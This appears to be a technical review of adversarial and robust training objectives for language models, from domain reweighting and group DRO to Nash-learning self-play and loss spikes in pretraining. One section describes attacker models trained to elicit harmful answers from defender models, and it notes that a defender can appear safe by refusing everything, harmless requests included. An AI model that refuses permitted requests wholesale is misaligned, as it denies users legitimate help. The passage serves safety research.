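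DoReMi was more consistent on a second dataset, which has only eight domains. Xie and colleagues ran it three times in a row on this dataset, using each round's weights to train the next round's reference model. The second and third rounds gave almost identical weights. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the second round's mixture did about as well as one trained on a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

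### Do the weights oscillate?

Yuan and colleagues plot DoReMi's weights during training and describe violent oscillations. Xie and colleagues' own plot shows the weights becoming fairly steady after 50,000 steps. The plots may not conflict, because Xie and colleagues smoothed their curves over roughly the last 100 steps, which would hide rapid oscillations. Yuan and colleagues also searched for weights using proxies with only 1 million parameters, so their plot may not show how a proxy hundreds of times larger behaves.

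Yuan and colleagues attribute the swings to noise, although they could also come from the game itself, as in the Dirac-GAN. Pretraining uses most text only once, so each step's estimate of a domain's loss comes from a small batch of new text, about 23 sequences per domain in DoReMi. Suppose two domains have the same true excess loss, but the measured gap between them has a random error of 0.05 at each step. After 400 steps, the accumulated error in the logarithm of their weight ratio is typically about 1, enough to make one weight 2.7 times the other. The drift would eventually correct itself, because the model improves on a domain that gets more weight.

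An ablation by Yuan and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed the probabilistic part of their method and adjusted the domain weights directly to lower the validation loss. Both the model and the weights were then updated to reduce a loss, with no adversary to cause a cycle. The weights still jittered violently and drifted towards concentrating almost entirely on one domain. Noise is therefore enough to produce erratic weights, though the ablation doesn't rule out some cycling in DoReMi as well.

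ByDoRe, proposed as a remedy, replaces the single set of domain weights with a probability distribution over possible weights. A small network predicts that distribution from the current domain losses, and a penalty limits how far it moves from uniform. With ByDoRe, the weights changed much more smoothly. But ByDoRe adjusts the mixture to improve performance on a chosen validation set, so part of the added stability comes from optimizing a different objective from group DRO's.

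*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the adversary but subtracts a penalty from its objective, equal to ν times the KL divergence between its weights and uniform weights. As in WARDEN, the adversary's best response is to make each weight proportional to an exponential of the loss, here exp(Lᵢ/ν) for a group with loss Lᵢ. If two groups' losses stay one unit apart and ν = 1, the larger weight stops at 73%, whereas in ordinary group DRO it would keep rising towards 100%.

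Their algorithm also applies optimistic updates like those in APRM, but only to the adversary, so the model trains against a forecast of the next domain weights. This needs almost no extra memory, because there are only a few dozen domain weights, compared with billions of model parameters. However, a forecast weight can be negative. If a domain's weight falls from 0.02 to 0.005, extending the trend gives −0.01, and the model would briefly train to do worse on that domain.

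Cao and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible worst-group loss, even with corrupted labels, but only for a model with a single neuron. They write that the extrapolated update "shows promise" in language model pretraining. The proof doesn't establish whether the update would have fixed DoReMi's larger proxy models.

### Regression and scaling laws

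Other methods find a mixture without an adversary. RegMix, by Liu and colleagues, trains 512 models with 1 million parameters each, each on a different random mixture of 17 Pile domains. It then fits a regression model that predicts a chosen validation loss from the domain weights, and uses it to search many untried mixtures. The large model trains on the average of the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. Each small model trains on a fixed mixture with an ordinary average loss, so the domain weights can't oscillate during training.

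The method assumes that if one mixture is better than another for small models trained briefly, it is also better for large models trained for longer. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. They checked it on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens, and found a 97% correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. This is strong evidence up to that size, but they did not repeat the check on larger models because it would have taken too much compute.

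Scaling-law methods instead fit a formula, often a power law in which the loss on a domain falls as n^−b when the model is trained on n tokens. Researchers estimate b from small runs and extrapolate to the full one. This takes fewer runs than RegMix but works only if the formula fits the data. Liu and colleagues plotted each domain's loss against its weight across their small models. A power law gives a straight line on a logarithmic plot, and only a set of generated mathematics problems came close to one. For most domains, the loss also depended heavily on the rest of the mixture.

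The table compares the mixtures on downstream tasks, using models with 1 billion parameters. AutoScale is a scaling-law method. The last column shows a harder test by Yuan and colleagues, who used training data only from GitHub and Enron Emails.

| Mixture | Liu and colleagues, 17 domains | Yuan and colleagues, 17 domains | Yuan and colleagues, two domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile default | 45.1% | 45.8% | 37.7% |
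| Pile-CC only | 46.8% | 47.8% | not applicable |
| DoReMi | 46.8% | 47.9% | 38.2% |
| RegMix | 47.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% |
| AutoScale | not tested | 46.2% | 35.5% |
| ByDoRe | not tested | 48.5% | 38.4% |

With 17 domains, DoReMi did about as well as training only on web pages (Pile-CC), and RegMix did slightly better than both. In a further comparison by Liu and colleagues, with five runs of each, DoReMi averaged 41.1%, Pile-CC alone 41.2% and RegMix 41.5%. These tests may understate DoReMi's performance, because both teams used 17 of the 22 domains and did not rerun DoReMi at full size on the smaller set. Still, the results suggest that much of DoReMi's benefit on such tasks came from the 61% of its mixture that was Pile-CC.

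RegMix drops the worst-case goal. Liu and colleagues instead minimised the loss on Pile-CC alone, because it predicted downstream performance best. The resulting mixture gave Pile-CC 87% and GitHub and Stack Exchange almost nothing, so a model trained on it would learn little about code. Liu and colleagues also found that proxies with 1 and 60 million parameters led to similar mixtures, and they present this as an advantage over DoReMi. But similar mixtures are easier to get when the target is a single domain and the solution is mostly to train on that domain.

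Regression can also target the worst case. Researchers could fit a separate regression model to predict each domain's loss, then search for the mixture whose largest predicted excess loss is smallest. This is still a min-max problem, but the regression models stay fixed during the search, so there aren't two players reacting to each other's updates. The difficulty would be accuracy, because the search tends to favor mixtures whose losses the models underestimate. Liu and colleagues say that their small runs revealed practical problems with trying to lower the loss on every domain at once.

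In the two-domain test, where the assumptions break, RegMix and AutoScale both did worse than the default mixture. As training went on, the loss on Enron Emails fell and then rose again, which no power law can fit, and it crossed the loss on GitHub. Yuan and colleagues call this crossing a violation of rank invariance, but the rank invariance that Liu and colleagues assume is about the ranking of mixtures, which can stay the same when the ranking of domains changes. Domain losses can cross even when both follow power laws exactly, as 3.0n^−0.05 and 3.2n^−0.08 do by n = 10. RegMix's low score is better evidence against it than the crossing is, though the score comes from one unusual pair of domains.

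DoReMi came within 0.2 points of the best result in that test, despite the oscillations that Yuan and colleagues criticise. Its adversary responds to losses as they occur, without a formula for how they will change, and averaging removes much of the noise from its weights. However, DoReMi requires a long proxy run, which has to be repeated whenever the domains change. Liu and colleagues estimate that finding DoReMi's mixture took about ten times as much compute as finding theirs.

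## What happens when robust and game objectives are used in post-training?

After pretraining, developers use post-training to teach a language model to follow instructions, reason and match people's preferences. Post-training data fall into recognisable groups, such as tasks, difficulty levels or populations, so a min-max objective can let an adversary shift weight towards the worst group. It can also make the model compete against another policy, which is a language model treated as a probability distribution over answers. Published runs seldom fail outright, but their designers constrain the adversary so tightly that it is often hard to tell how much it contributes.

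### Group DRO for reasoning

Reinforcement learning on maths problems usually treats every prompt alike. GRPO, which GAD also uses, has the model write the same number of answers to each problem and weights all problems equally. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent project, instead applies group DRO to prompts binned by difficulty.

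The bins depend on the model's current ability. Each time a prompt comes up, a classifier records whether any of eight sampled answers is correct. Averaging these results over the prompt's recent visits gives an estimate of pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. Prompts with an estimate below 0.1 go into the lowest of ten bins, those from 0.1 to 0.2 go into the next, and so on. As the model improves, prompts move into higher bins.

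Ordinary group DRO has fixed groups, so letting prompts move between bins adds a new source of instability. The training set has about 14,100 problems and each step uses 256 of them, so each prompt comes up about once every 55 steps. After one visit its estimate can only be 0 or 1, and for the next few visits a single lucky answer can move it across several bins. A prompt therefore changes bins only when its estimate passes a boundary by a set margin, a rule called hysteresis. With a margin of 0.03, for example, a prompt in the bin from 0.3 to 0.4 would move up at 0.43 and return only if its estimate fell to 0.37. The margin stops prompts near a boundary from flipping back and forth, but it does not prevent the large early jumps. Panaganti and colleagues list noisy early estimates among the method's limitations.

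The adversary keeps a score S for each bin and turns it into a weight w:

S(b) ← 0.88 S(b) + 0.12 × (mean loss in bin b)
w(b) = exp(0.65 S(b))

Each answer's training signal is multiplied by its bin's weight, with a cap of 15. Using the mean loss keeps a bin from gaining weight just because it holds many prompts.

The smoothing limits how much the adversary concentrates its weight. In basic group DRO, losses add up over the whole run, so a group whose loss stays one unit above another's ends up with nearly all the weight. With smoothing, an old loss's contribution to the score halves within six steps, and the same permanent gap makes one weight only 1.9 times the other, a split of 66% to 34%. Panaganti and colleagues show that a rule of this kind approximates a different objective, which adds a bonus for spreading the adversary's weight and always gives the adversary a single best response.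 That objective can exceed the true worst-bin loss by up to log(10)/0.65, or about 3.5, which is a loose guarantee when the reward for an answer is either −1 or 1.

A separate method, Rollout-GDRO, keeps the weights unchanged and varies the number of answers per prompt from 2 to 12, with an average of four. Extra answers help most where the training signal is noisy, and the best number is proportional to the square root of the variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, the best split is two answers per prompt in the first and six in the second, which cuts the total variance by 20% compared with four each. The table shows pass@8 on a set of reasoning tests.

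| Model | GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The average relative gain is 10.6% for reweighting and 10.1% for reallocation. Panaganti and colleagues call both components adversaries and never ran them together. But the reallocation of answers is designed to improve the model's training, so its objective doesn't conflict with the model's and can't start a cycle. Its similar results suggest that gains of this size don't require an adversary.

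As with GAD and BigGAN, the scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so a run that deteriorated later would still score well. The settings specify 1,000 training steps, but the 1.7-billion-parameter model's plots end at step 605.

The most direct evidence on stability comes from a smaller test on the MATH benchmark. Without the smoothed scores, a group DRO adversary concentrated on about 12 groups, which Panaganti and colleagues describe as instability. With smoothing, it covered about 24. Accuracy on the worst group was 39.6% with smoothing, 37.7% without it, and 33.9% for GRPO. The unsmoothed version therefore did not ruin the model, but it improved worst-group accuracy less.

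### An adversary that doesn't pick the worst group

A worst-case adversary should favour the bin of prompts that the model almost never solves. Early in training, Panaganti and colleagues' adversary instead favoured bins that the model solved more often than the typical prompt. They interpret this as a focus on problems that the model is ready to learn, which is a sensible way to train but does not match the group DRO objective.

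The definition of the loss may be part of the reason. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a prompt's answers from each answer's reward, so the results sum to zero for easy and hard prompts alike. The loss as defined in the paper therefore consists only of the KL penalty, which has a weight of 0.001, until the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answers. It is not obvious that this penalty measures difficulty. The negative average reward would measure it directly, and the paper mentions this option in its theoretical part.

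GRPO also protects the model when the adversary picks impossible prompts. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, their centred rewards are all zero, so multiplying them by 15 has no effect. In pretraining, by contrast, group DRO can put most of its weight on unpredictable text, which will keep producing large gradients.

The extra computation is small. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the stage that includes the adversary's update took 0.36 seconds per step instead of 0.04. The convergence theorem covers only the average iterate under convex losses, and Panaganti and colleagues say that neural policies don't meet its assumptions.

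### Groups of people who disagree

Preference training usually pools everyone's judgements, so a minority's preferences can have little effect on the model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the odds of the preferred one over the rejected one, relative to a reference model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the DPO loss in group DRO, with each population as a group. Its method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name.

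The algorithm draws examples in proportion to group size, then multiplies each loss by N/N_g, where N is the total number of examples and N_g is the number in the group. Ramesh and colleagues analysed several sampling schemes and chose this one as the most numerically stable. They tested it on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had between 309 and 712 questions, so an example from the smallest group counted about 2.3 times as much as one from the largest before the adversary's weights were applied.

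This test used the squared loss that CAPO uses in place of the DPO loss. Over five seeds, the method improved loss and accuracy for the worst group and narrowed the differences between countries. The adversary shifted weight to the two groups that the model had handled worst from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order listed, one of them is Japan, which had the most data. In that case, the adversary was responding to difficulty and not just to scarcity, and fixed weights based on group size would not have accounted for that difficulty.

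Ramesh and colleagues expect no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and they warn that a pure worst-case objective may lower average performance. They prove convergence for the average iterate when only a model's last layer is trained, but their algorithm returns the last iterate, so the proof doesn't cover the model a developer would use.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, deals with disagreement by learning a separate reward model for each population. At each round it finds the population with the lowest expected reward and trains the policy for that one alone. Sagawa and colleagues found the same all-or-nothing choice unstable in some settings, although here a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. In experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, Chakraborty and colleagues reported that win rates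 rose by about 16% on average over ordinary training with a single reward model, and by about 33% for minority groups. These are final results, so they don't rule out that the policy swung between populations during training.

### Balancing helpfulness, code and safety

Groups can also be tasks. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, start by training a specialist on each task with DPO. They then train one generalist to match all the specialists:

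min over θ of max over i of the mean over task i of max(L(θ, z) − L(θᵢ, z), 0)

Here θᵢ is the specialist for task i and z is an example. Like DoReMi, the method uses excess loss, but it clips the loss that trains the model as well as the one that guides the adversary. Once the generalist does as well as the specialist on an example, that example has no further effect.

Corrado and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B, using data for helpfulness, coding and harmlessness. Their ablations let readers separate the effect of the adversary from that of the clipping. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks when tasks are sampled during training either equally or in proportion to the adversary's weights.

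| Sampling | Ordinary loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Adversarial | 51.4% | 53.2% |

The adversary adds 6.5 points without clipping but only 1.1 points with it. Either the adversary or clipping alone gives most of the benefit, much as either of SMART's two terms did on a small dataset, probably because both limit overfitting to a task the model has already learned. Without clipping, the generalist's loss on the coding data fell below the specialist's within half a pass, and its score on one coding test dropped below the original model's. Corrado and colleagues evaluated only one model per method, so the 1.1-point difference could be chance.

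They also tried DoReMi's approach of averaging the adversary's weights and training again with those weights fixed. With resampling, the score fell from 53.2% to 50.7%. With loss reweighting, it fell only from 54.4% to 54.1%. Changing the weights during training may therefore help, but the evidence is mixed.

The resampling version uses an algorithm called EXP3 to estimate the loss of tasks it rarely samples. EXP3 divides each observed loss by the probability of sampling that task. A small probability can make this estimate enormous, so the method mixes 10% of a uniform distribution into the sampling weights. With three tasks, each then gets at least 3.3% of the samples.

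The proof divides by the weight after this mixing, but the published pseudocode divides by the weight before it. Suppose a task's weight has fallen to 1% and its excess loss is 0.05. Dividing by the mixed weight multiplies the task's weight by about 3 before rescaling, while dividing by the unmixed weight multiplies it by 148. If the code follows the pseudocode, a task with a low weight could regain weight very abruptly. The experiments also used a step size of 1, twelve times what the proof prescribes for three tasks. Even so, in the two-task run that Corrado and colleagues plot, the weights moved towards chat data, moved partway back towards code as the gap closed, and settled.

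Resampling did clearly better than reweighting in one test designed to expose reweighting's weakness. The data consisted of ten copies of a 250-example coding task, each counted as a separate task, and one safety task with 10,000 examples. Reweighting drew only one example in eleven from the safety data, whatever its weight, and at most 90% of the model's answers were non-toxic. Resampling drew more safety examples and raised that figure to almost 100%. This fits Xie and colleagues' suspicion that reweighting held back DoReMi's larger proxies. But reweighting scored higher in two of the three main experiments.

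The whole procedure takes about as much compute as two DPO runs, whatever the number of tasks.

### Three adversaries in one objective

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines worst-case groups, prompts and labels. Its adversary can shift weight between groups, perturb prompt embeddings, and flip up to a fraction ρ of the preference labels.

The label adversary needs no training, because its best response has a formula. If M is the DPO margin, a scaled measure of how much the model favours the preferred answer, the worst-case loss is

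log(1 + e^−M) + ρ max(M, 0)

The DPO loss alone keeps falling as M grows. But when ρ is between 0 and 0.5, the loss has a minimum at M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 4.6 for ρ = 0.01 and 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. The maximisation therefore becomes a penalty on overconfidence, and there is no second player whose training could lag.

The other two adversaries are tightly constrained. Embedding attacks take one gradient step. Jian and Yang let the group adversary move between 1% and 20% of the total weight away from the training shares, so a group with 3% of the data can reach at most 23%. They tested the method on preferences between continuations of short social media posts, which they clustered into six groups. The table shows accuracy on the worst group after the groups' shares changed.

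| Training | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Group adversary only | 76.8% | 83.4% |
| All three adversaries | 81.7% | 83.5% |

The group adversary alone made almost no difference, even though this test changed the group shares. On the Qwen model, the embedding attack alone reached 80.4%, so it probably accounts for most of the improvement. A tightly limited adversary is unlikely to destabilise training, but it may be too weak to help.

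Jian and Yang found that results varied little with the group limit but got worse when ρ was too large. On UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, training a 1-billion-parameter model took about 15 minutes longer than with DPO, mostly because of the embedding attack. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At the best setting, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 75.4% to 79.6%, while most other scores changed little. They report no oscillation or divergence, though these runs made only one pass through the data.

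### When preferences go round in a circle

In a game between policies, the opponent is a whole language model, often a copy of the one in training. The motivation is that people's preferences don't always fit a single scale. Suppose three equally large groups of raters compare a concise answer, a detailed one and a friendly one:

- Group A ranks them concise, detailed, friendly.
- Group B ranks them detailed, friendly, concise.
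- Group C ranks them friendly, concise, detailed.

If two thirds of raters prefer concise answers to detailed ones, two thirds prefer detailed to friendly, and two thirds prefer friendly to concise, the majority preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. No reward model can represent this cycle, because the concise answer would need a higher reward than itself.

A game avoids this difficulty. Two policies each produce an answer, and each is trained to win the comparison as often as possible. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can raise its win rate by changing alone. Here, the equilibrium is for both policies to give each of the three kinds of answer a third of the time, which wins half of all comparisons against any opponent.

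Self-play doesn't settle at the equilibrium on its own. Suppose that at each step the model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × its win rate against the current policy), then rescales. If concise answers become common, friendly ones win more often and increase. Detailed answers then start to beat the friendly ones, and concise answers later return. Close to the equilibrium, each step multiplies the policy's distance from it by √(1 + η²/108). At η = 1, the policy completes a cycle about every 65 steps, and its distance from the equilibrium grows tenfold in 500 steps. Eventually the model gives almost only one kind of answer at a time, so any single checkpoint would show a collapse in diversity.

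If the steps are small, the average of the policies still approaches one third for each kind of answer, because this update has low regret. This means that over the whole run, no fixed answer would have won much more often than the policies the model used. If the average favoured one kind of answer, another kind would have beaten it consistently, and the update would have shifted the model towards that other kind.

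### Why not use the average?

A language model's policy is much harder to average than DoReMi's adversary, which has only 22 weights. To reproduce the average policy exactly, a developer would have to keep the checkpoints and pick one at random for each prompt. A hundred checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and users would see the model's style change between prompts, for example from concise to friendly.

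Averaging the checkpoints' parameters produces one model, but not the average policy, because the probabilities depend nonlinearly on the parameters. Parameter averages often work well when the checkpoints are similar, but checkpoints from a cycle may not be. The proofs about average policies also don't apply to parameter averages. A developer could also train a new model to imitate the mixture, but that requires another training run.

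Most developers therefore release the last iterate or a selected checkpoint. AutoMixAlign has the same gap between theory and practice as Ramesh and colleagues' method, because its theorem bounds each task's loss averaged over all training steps, not the final model's loss.

### How a KL penalty makes the last iterate converge

Rémi Munos and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Their players maximise or minimise

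P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

where μ is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The win rate P is linear in each policy's probabilities, so several policies can be equally good responses to the same opponent. The KL term is strictly curved, which leaves exactly one best response to each opponent. This also makes the equilibrium unique. In a zero-sum game, strategies from two different equilibria can be swapped, so if there were two equilibria, some opponent would have two best responses, which the penalty rules out.

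Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, mixes the current policy with the reference at each step and improves the model against that mixture. They prove that its last iterate converges to the equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, take an equal mix of answers as the reference. Adding the penalty to the self-play update then changes the multiplier on the squared distance to

(1 − ητ)² + η²/108

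At η = 1 and τ = 0.05, the policy spirals inwards, and its distance from the equilibrium halves about every 15 steps. At τ = 0.001, it still spirals outwards unless η is below about 0.22. GAD and Panaganti et al. both use a KL weight of 0.001. Their rewards are on different scales, so this threshold doesn't apply to them, but adding a KL penalty does not by itself guarantee stability.

A strong penalty also has a disadvantage, because it keeps the model close to a reference that is rarely an equal mix. Suppose the original model gives concise answers 80% of the time, and detailed and friendly answers 10% each. At τ = 1, the unique equilibrium is 80% concise, 9% detailed and 11% friendly. Training is stable but hardly changes the model, and an opponent that always gave friendly answers would beat it in 62% of comparisons.

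Munos and colleagues tested a practical version of Nash-MD on summarising Reddit posts. The best results came from training against opponents between the current policy and the original one, rather than against either extreme. This modestly supports the theory in a language model, but the results measure summary quality and don't show whether the version without a penalty cycled.

Later methods try to keep the stability without the bias towards the original model. Magnetic Preference Optimization (Mingzhi Wang and colleagues, 2024) and COMAL (Yixin Liu and colleagues, 2024) solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. Both have proofs that the last iterate reaches the equilibrium of the unpenalised game.

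In the example, the number of rounds depends heavily on τ. Near the equilibrium, each round at τ = 0.05 reduces the distance to it by a factor of about 2.2. At τ = 1, halving the distance takes about 150 rounds because each solution stays so close to its reference. Each round is itself a training run, so a developer can run only a few. Weaker penalties make more progress per round, but they also need smaller, more careful steps.

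In 2025, Runlong Zhou and colleagues proposed extragradient preference optimisation. Each update takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient from the original point. Like the optimistic updates in APRM, this counters the rotation by anticipating the opponent's next move. Their last-iterate guarantee holds for the game with or without the KL penalty.

COMAL has the best-known language model results. Yixin Liu and colleagues report that it won at least 60.2% of comparisons against every rival method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and at least 56.8% with Qwen2.5-7B. These win rates are good evidence that COMAL produces a better model, but not that it converges. In a circular game, a policy can beat several rivals and still lose to an untested one. Comparing checkpoints from a single run would test convergence more directly. If the policy were cycling, a late checkpoint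 would beat the one just before it but lose to a much earlier one.

The proofs also treat a policy as a table of probabilities that training can set freely. In a language model, changing a parameter affects the probabilities for many prompts at once, and gradients are estimated from a limited sample of answers. The KL penalty makes the game strictly curved in the probabilities, but not in the parameters.

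### Attackers and defenders that train together

The same game is more obviously adversarial in safety training, where an attacker model writes prompts meant to produce harmful answers and a defender model tries to answer safely. The attacker learns a strategy that it keeps from one step to the next, whereas CAT and R2D2 search for a new alteration to a prompt. The attacker can therefore lag behind the defender or overtake it.

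If the defender blocks nearly all attacks, training tends to stall instead of diverging. Suppose the attacker learns with GRPO from groups of eight attacks, and each attack succeeds 1% of the time. All eight will fail in about 92% of groups, and the attacker learns nothing from those groups. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are uninformative. A defender can also reach this state by refusing everything, so a falling attack success rate is weak evidence that the defender has improved unless the developer also measures refusals of harmless requests.

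The attacker can also fail by repeating one prompt that works. That prompt will keep working against a frozen defender. A defender that keeps learning will eventually resist it, forcing the attacker to find another, much as a co-trained discriminator discouraged cheating in VARL.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu et al., 2025) supports this argument. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one language model alternates between attacking and defending while a reward model judges the results. The model's attacks were 21.8% more diverse, by a measure that compares the meanings of sentences, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Its defence was 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful prompts, than that of a defender trained against a fixed attacker. In this comparison, self-play reduced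 the loss of diversity, and the defender benefited from facing an opponent that kept changing.

These results don't settle whether training cycles, because diversity within one batch of attacks doesn't show whether the defender still resists attacks from much earlier in training. RARO's critic forgot old tricks until a replay buffer reintroduced them, and a defender could forget old attacks in the same way. To check, developers would have to save the attackers at regular intervals and test the final defender against all of them.

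AdvGame, which Anselm Paulus and colleagues introduced in December 2025, uses separate attacker and defender models in a game where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. A judge compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them individually, which may make the reward harder to exploit. Paulus and colleagues report a defender that is more helpful and harder to attack. But because the game isn't zero-sum, a weak KL penalty doesn't guarantee a single solution as it does in Nash learning.

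## Is ordinary training of large language models any more stable?

Ordinary training also fails, often enough that developers plan for it. They save the model every few hundred steps, monitor the loss automatically and rewind the run when the loss jumps. A failed min-max run is therefore weak evidence that the adversary caused the failure, unless an ordinary run with the same model, data and settings succeeded. Singh and colleagues had such a comparison at 1.2 billion parameters, where SAM broke down and AdamW finished the same test. DoReMi also compared its 1-billion-parameter proxy with an ordinary model, and the proxy performed worse but finished its run.

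### Loss spikes in pretraining

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. The best-known early account is Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's loss spiked roughly 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026). Each time, the developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The data alone did not cause the spikes, since the PaLM team saw none when it replayed the same batches from different checkpoints (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, 2026).

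*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full training record for six open models. It counts a spike when the loss rises far above its recent median, and a rollback when the developers rewind a run by more than 250 steps. The spike counts below include spikes from stretches of training that the developers later discarded. The two largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token.

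| Parameters | Steps | Spikes | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 67 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 226 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 509 | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 105 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (4.6 billion active) | 1,100,000 | 33 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion (23 billion active) | 450,000 | 376 | 40 | 8.9 |

The largest model was the least stable, but size doesn't explain the differences among the others. The 7-billion-parameter model needed over three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion-parameter model, although both trained on the same batches in the same order. The 7-billion-parameter model's learning rate was twice as high, but the 3.7-billion-parameter model had a higher rate still and needed only one rollback.

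In the largest model's worst stretch, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. Restarting from step 199,500 usually brought the spike back. Restarting from step 196,000 got past it, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. The run then restarted more than 40 times from step 200,500 before a deeper rollback fixed the problem. The deepest rollback of the run discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, which is under 1% of the training data.

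The timing of spikes may depend on the learning rate. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model from the same project. Most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, as the learning rate gradually fell. The larger K2-Horizon models kept their learning rate at its peak, and their spikes continued until late in training.

Automatic rewinding works because the loss has a fixed meaning. K2-Horizon's monitor triggers a restart when ten consecutive losses exceed 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2. In a min-max run, the same rise could mean only that the adversary had improved, and the loss could stay steady while the model and adversary cycled without settling. A rollback would have to restore a trained adversary as well as the model.

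### A spike with two parameters

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives a minimal example of a loss spike. The model has two parameters, and its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. The lowest points form a curved valley where w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². If the step size η is too large, so that

η(w₁² + w₂²) > 2

then a gradient step overshoots the valley floor and lands higher on the opposite side. The loss grows as the parameters bounce between the two sides, until they reach a flatter part of the valley. With η = 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps and then settles where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of 2.11.

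Simultaneous steps in the xy game spiral outwards at any constant step size, but here a small enough step prevents the spike, and training can recover even if a larger step causes one. If spikes in large models work the same way, which is still an open question, ordinary training has an advantage over a min-max game.

### How attention logits grow

One well-studied cause of instability is in attention, the operation that sets how much each token draws on the others. Each token has a query vector q and a key vector k, and the attention logit between two tokens is q·k/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, each proportional to e raised to its logit.

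The gradient of the logit with respect to q is k/√d, so a longer key produces a larger update to the query, and a longer query produces a larger update to the key. *QUEST* (2026) describes the resulting feedback. If attending to a token lowers the loss, training lengthens that token's key, which makes the related queries grow faster. Wortsman and colleagues, in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), found that logits grew because queries and keys became longer, not because they became better aligned.

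Suppose two tokens have logits of 3 and 2, and therefore weights of 73% and 27%. If all queries and keys become four times as long, the logits become 48 and 32, and the first token gets almost all the weight. Two problems follow:

- The gradient through the softmax is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the first token's weight. It falls from 0.2 to about 0.0000001, so training can hardly correct a bad choice.
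- The weights become very sensitive wherever two tokens are nearly tied. Lengthening one key by 5% raises a logit of 3 by 0.15, which multiplies that token's odds by 1.16. The same change raises a logit of 48 by 2.4, which multiplies the odds by 11.

An update that was safe early in training can therefore change the model's output abruptly later on.

A common remedy, QK-norm, rescales every query and key to a standard length before computing the logit. *IMU-1* (2026) uses a version that multiplies the result by a learned number γ, so γ limits how large the logits can grow. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the instability in small models by raising the learning rate, and found that QK-norm worked there too. Researchers can therefore study at least some large-scale failures without training a large model.

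Moonshot AI used a different remedy, QK-Clip, for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter mixture of experts unrelated to K2-Horizon. QK-Clip acts only when the largest logit in a training step exceeds a threshold t. According to a post by Kimi, it then multiplies the query weights by η^α and the key weights by η^(1−α), where η = t/(largest logit). With a threshold of 100, a largest logit of 400 and α = ½, QK-Clip would halve both sets of weights. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, so frequent rollbacks are not inevitable at this size.

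### Failures that arrive late

Another kind of failure begins in the output logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token. AdamW scales each parameter's update separately, which can make the average output logit drift. This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Computers round numbers, however, and most large models train partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Suppose two tokens have logits of 1 and 0, which makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second. If both logits drift up by 300, they become 301 and 300. Both round to 300, so the two tokens become equally likely.

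Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by training 28-million-parameter models with different levels of precision in the output layer. The runs with the lowest precision failed first, those with mixed precision failed later, and those with 32-bit precision remained stable across all five seeds. Two runs with 404-million-parameter models had almost the same loss for most of training, but then the run with the higher learning rate deteriorated and never recovered.

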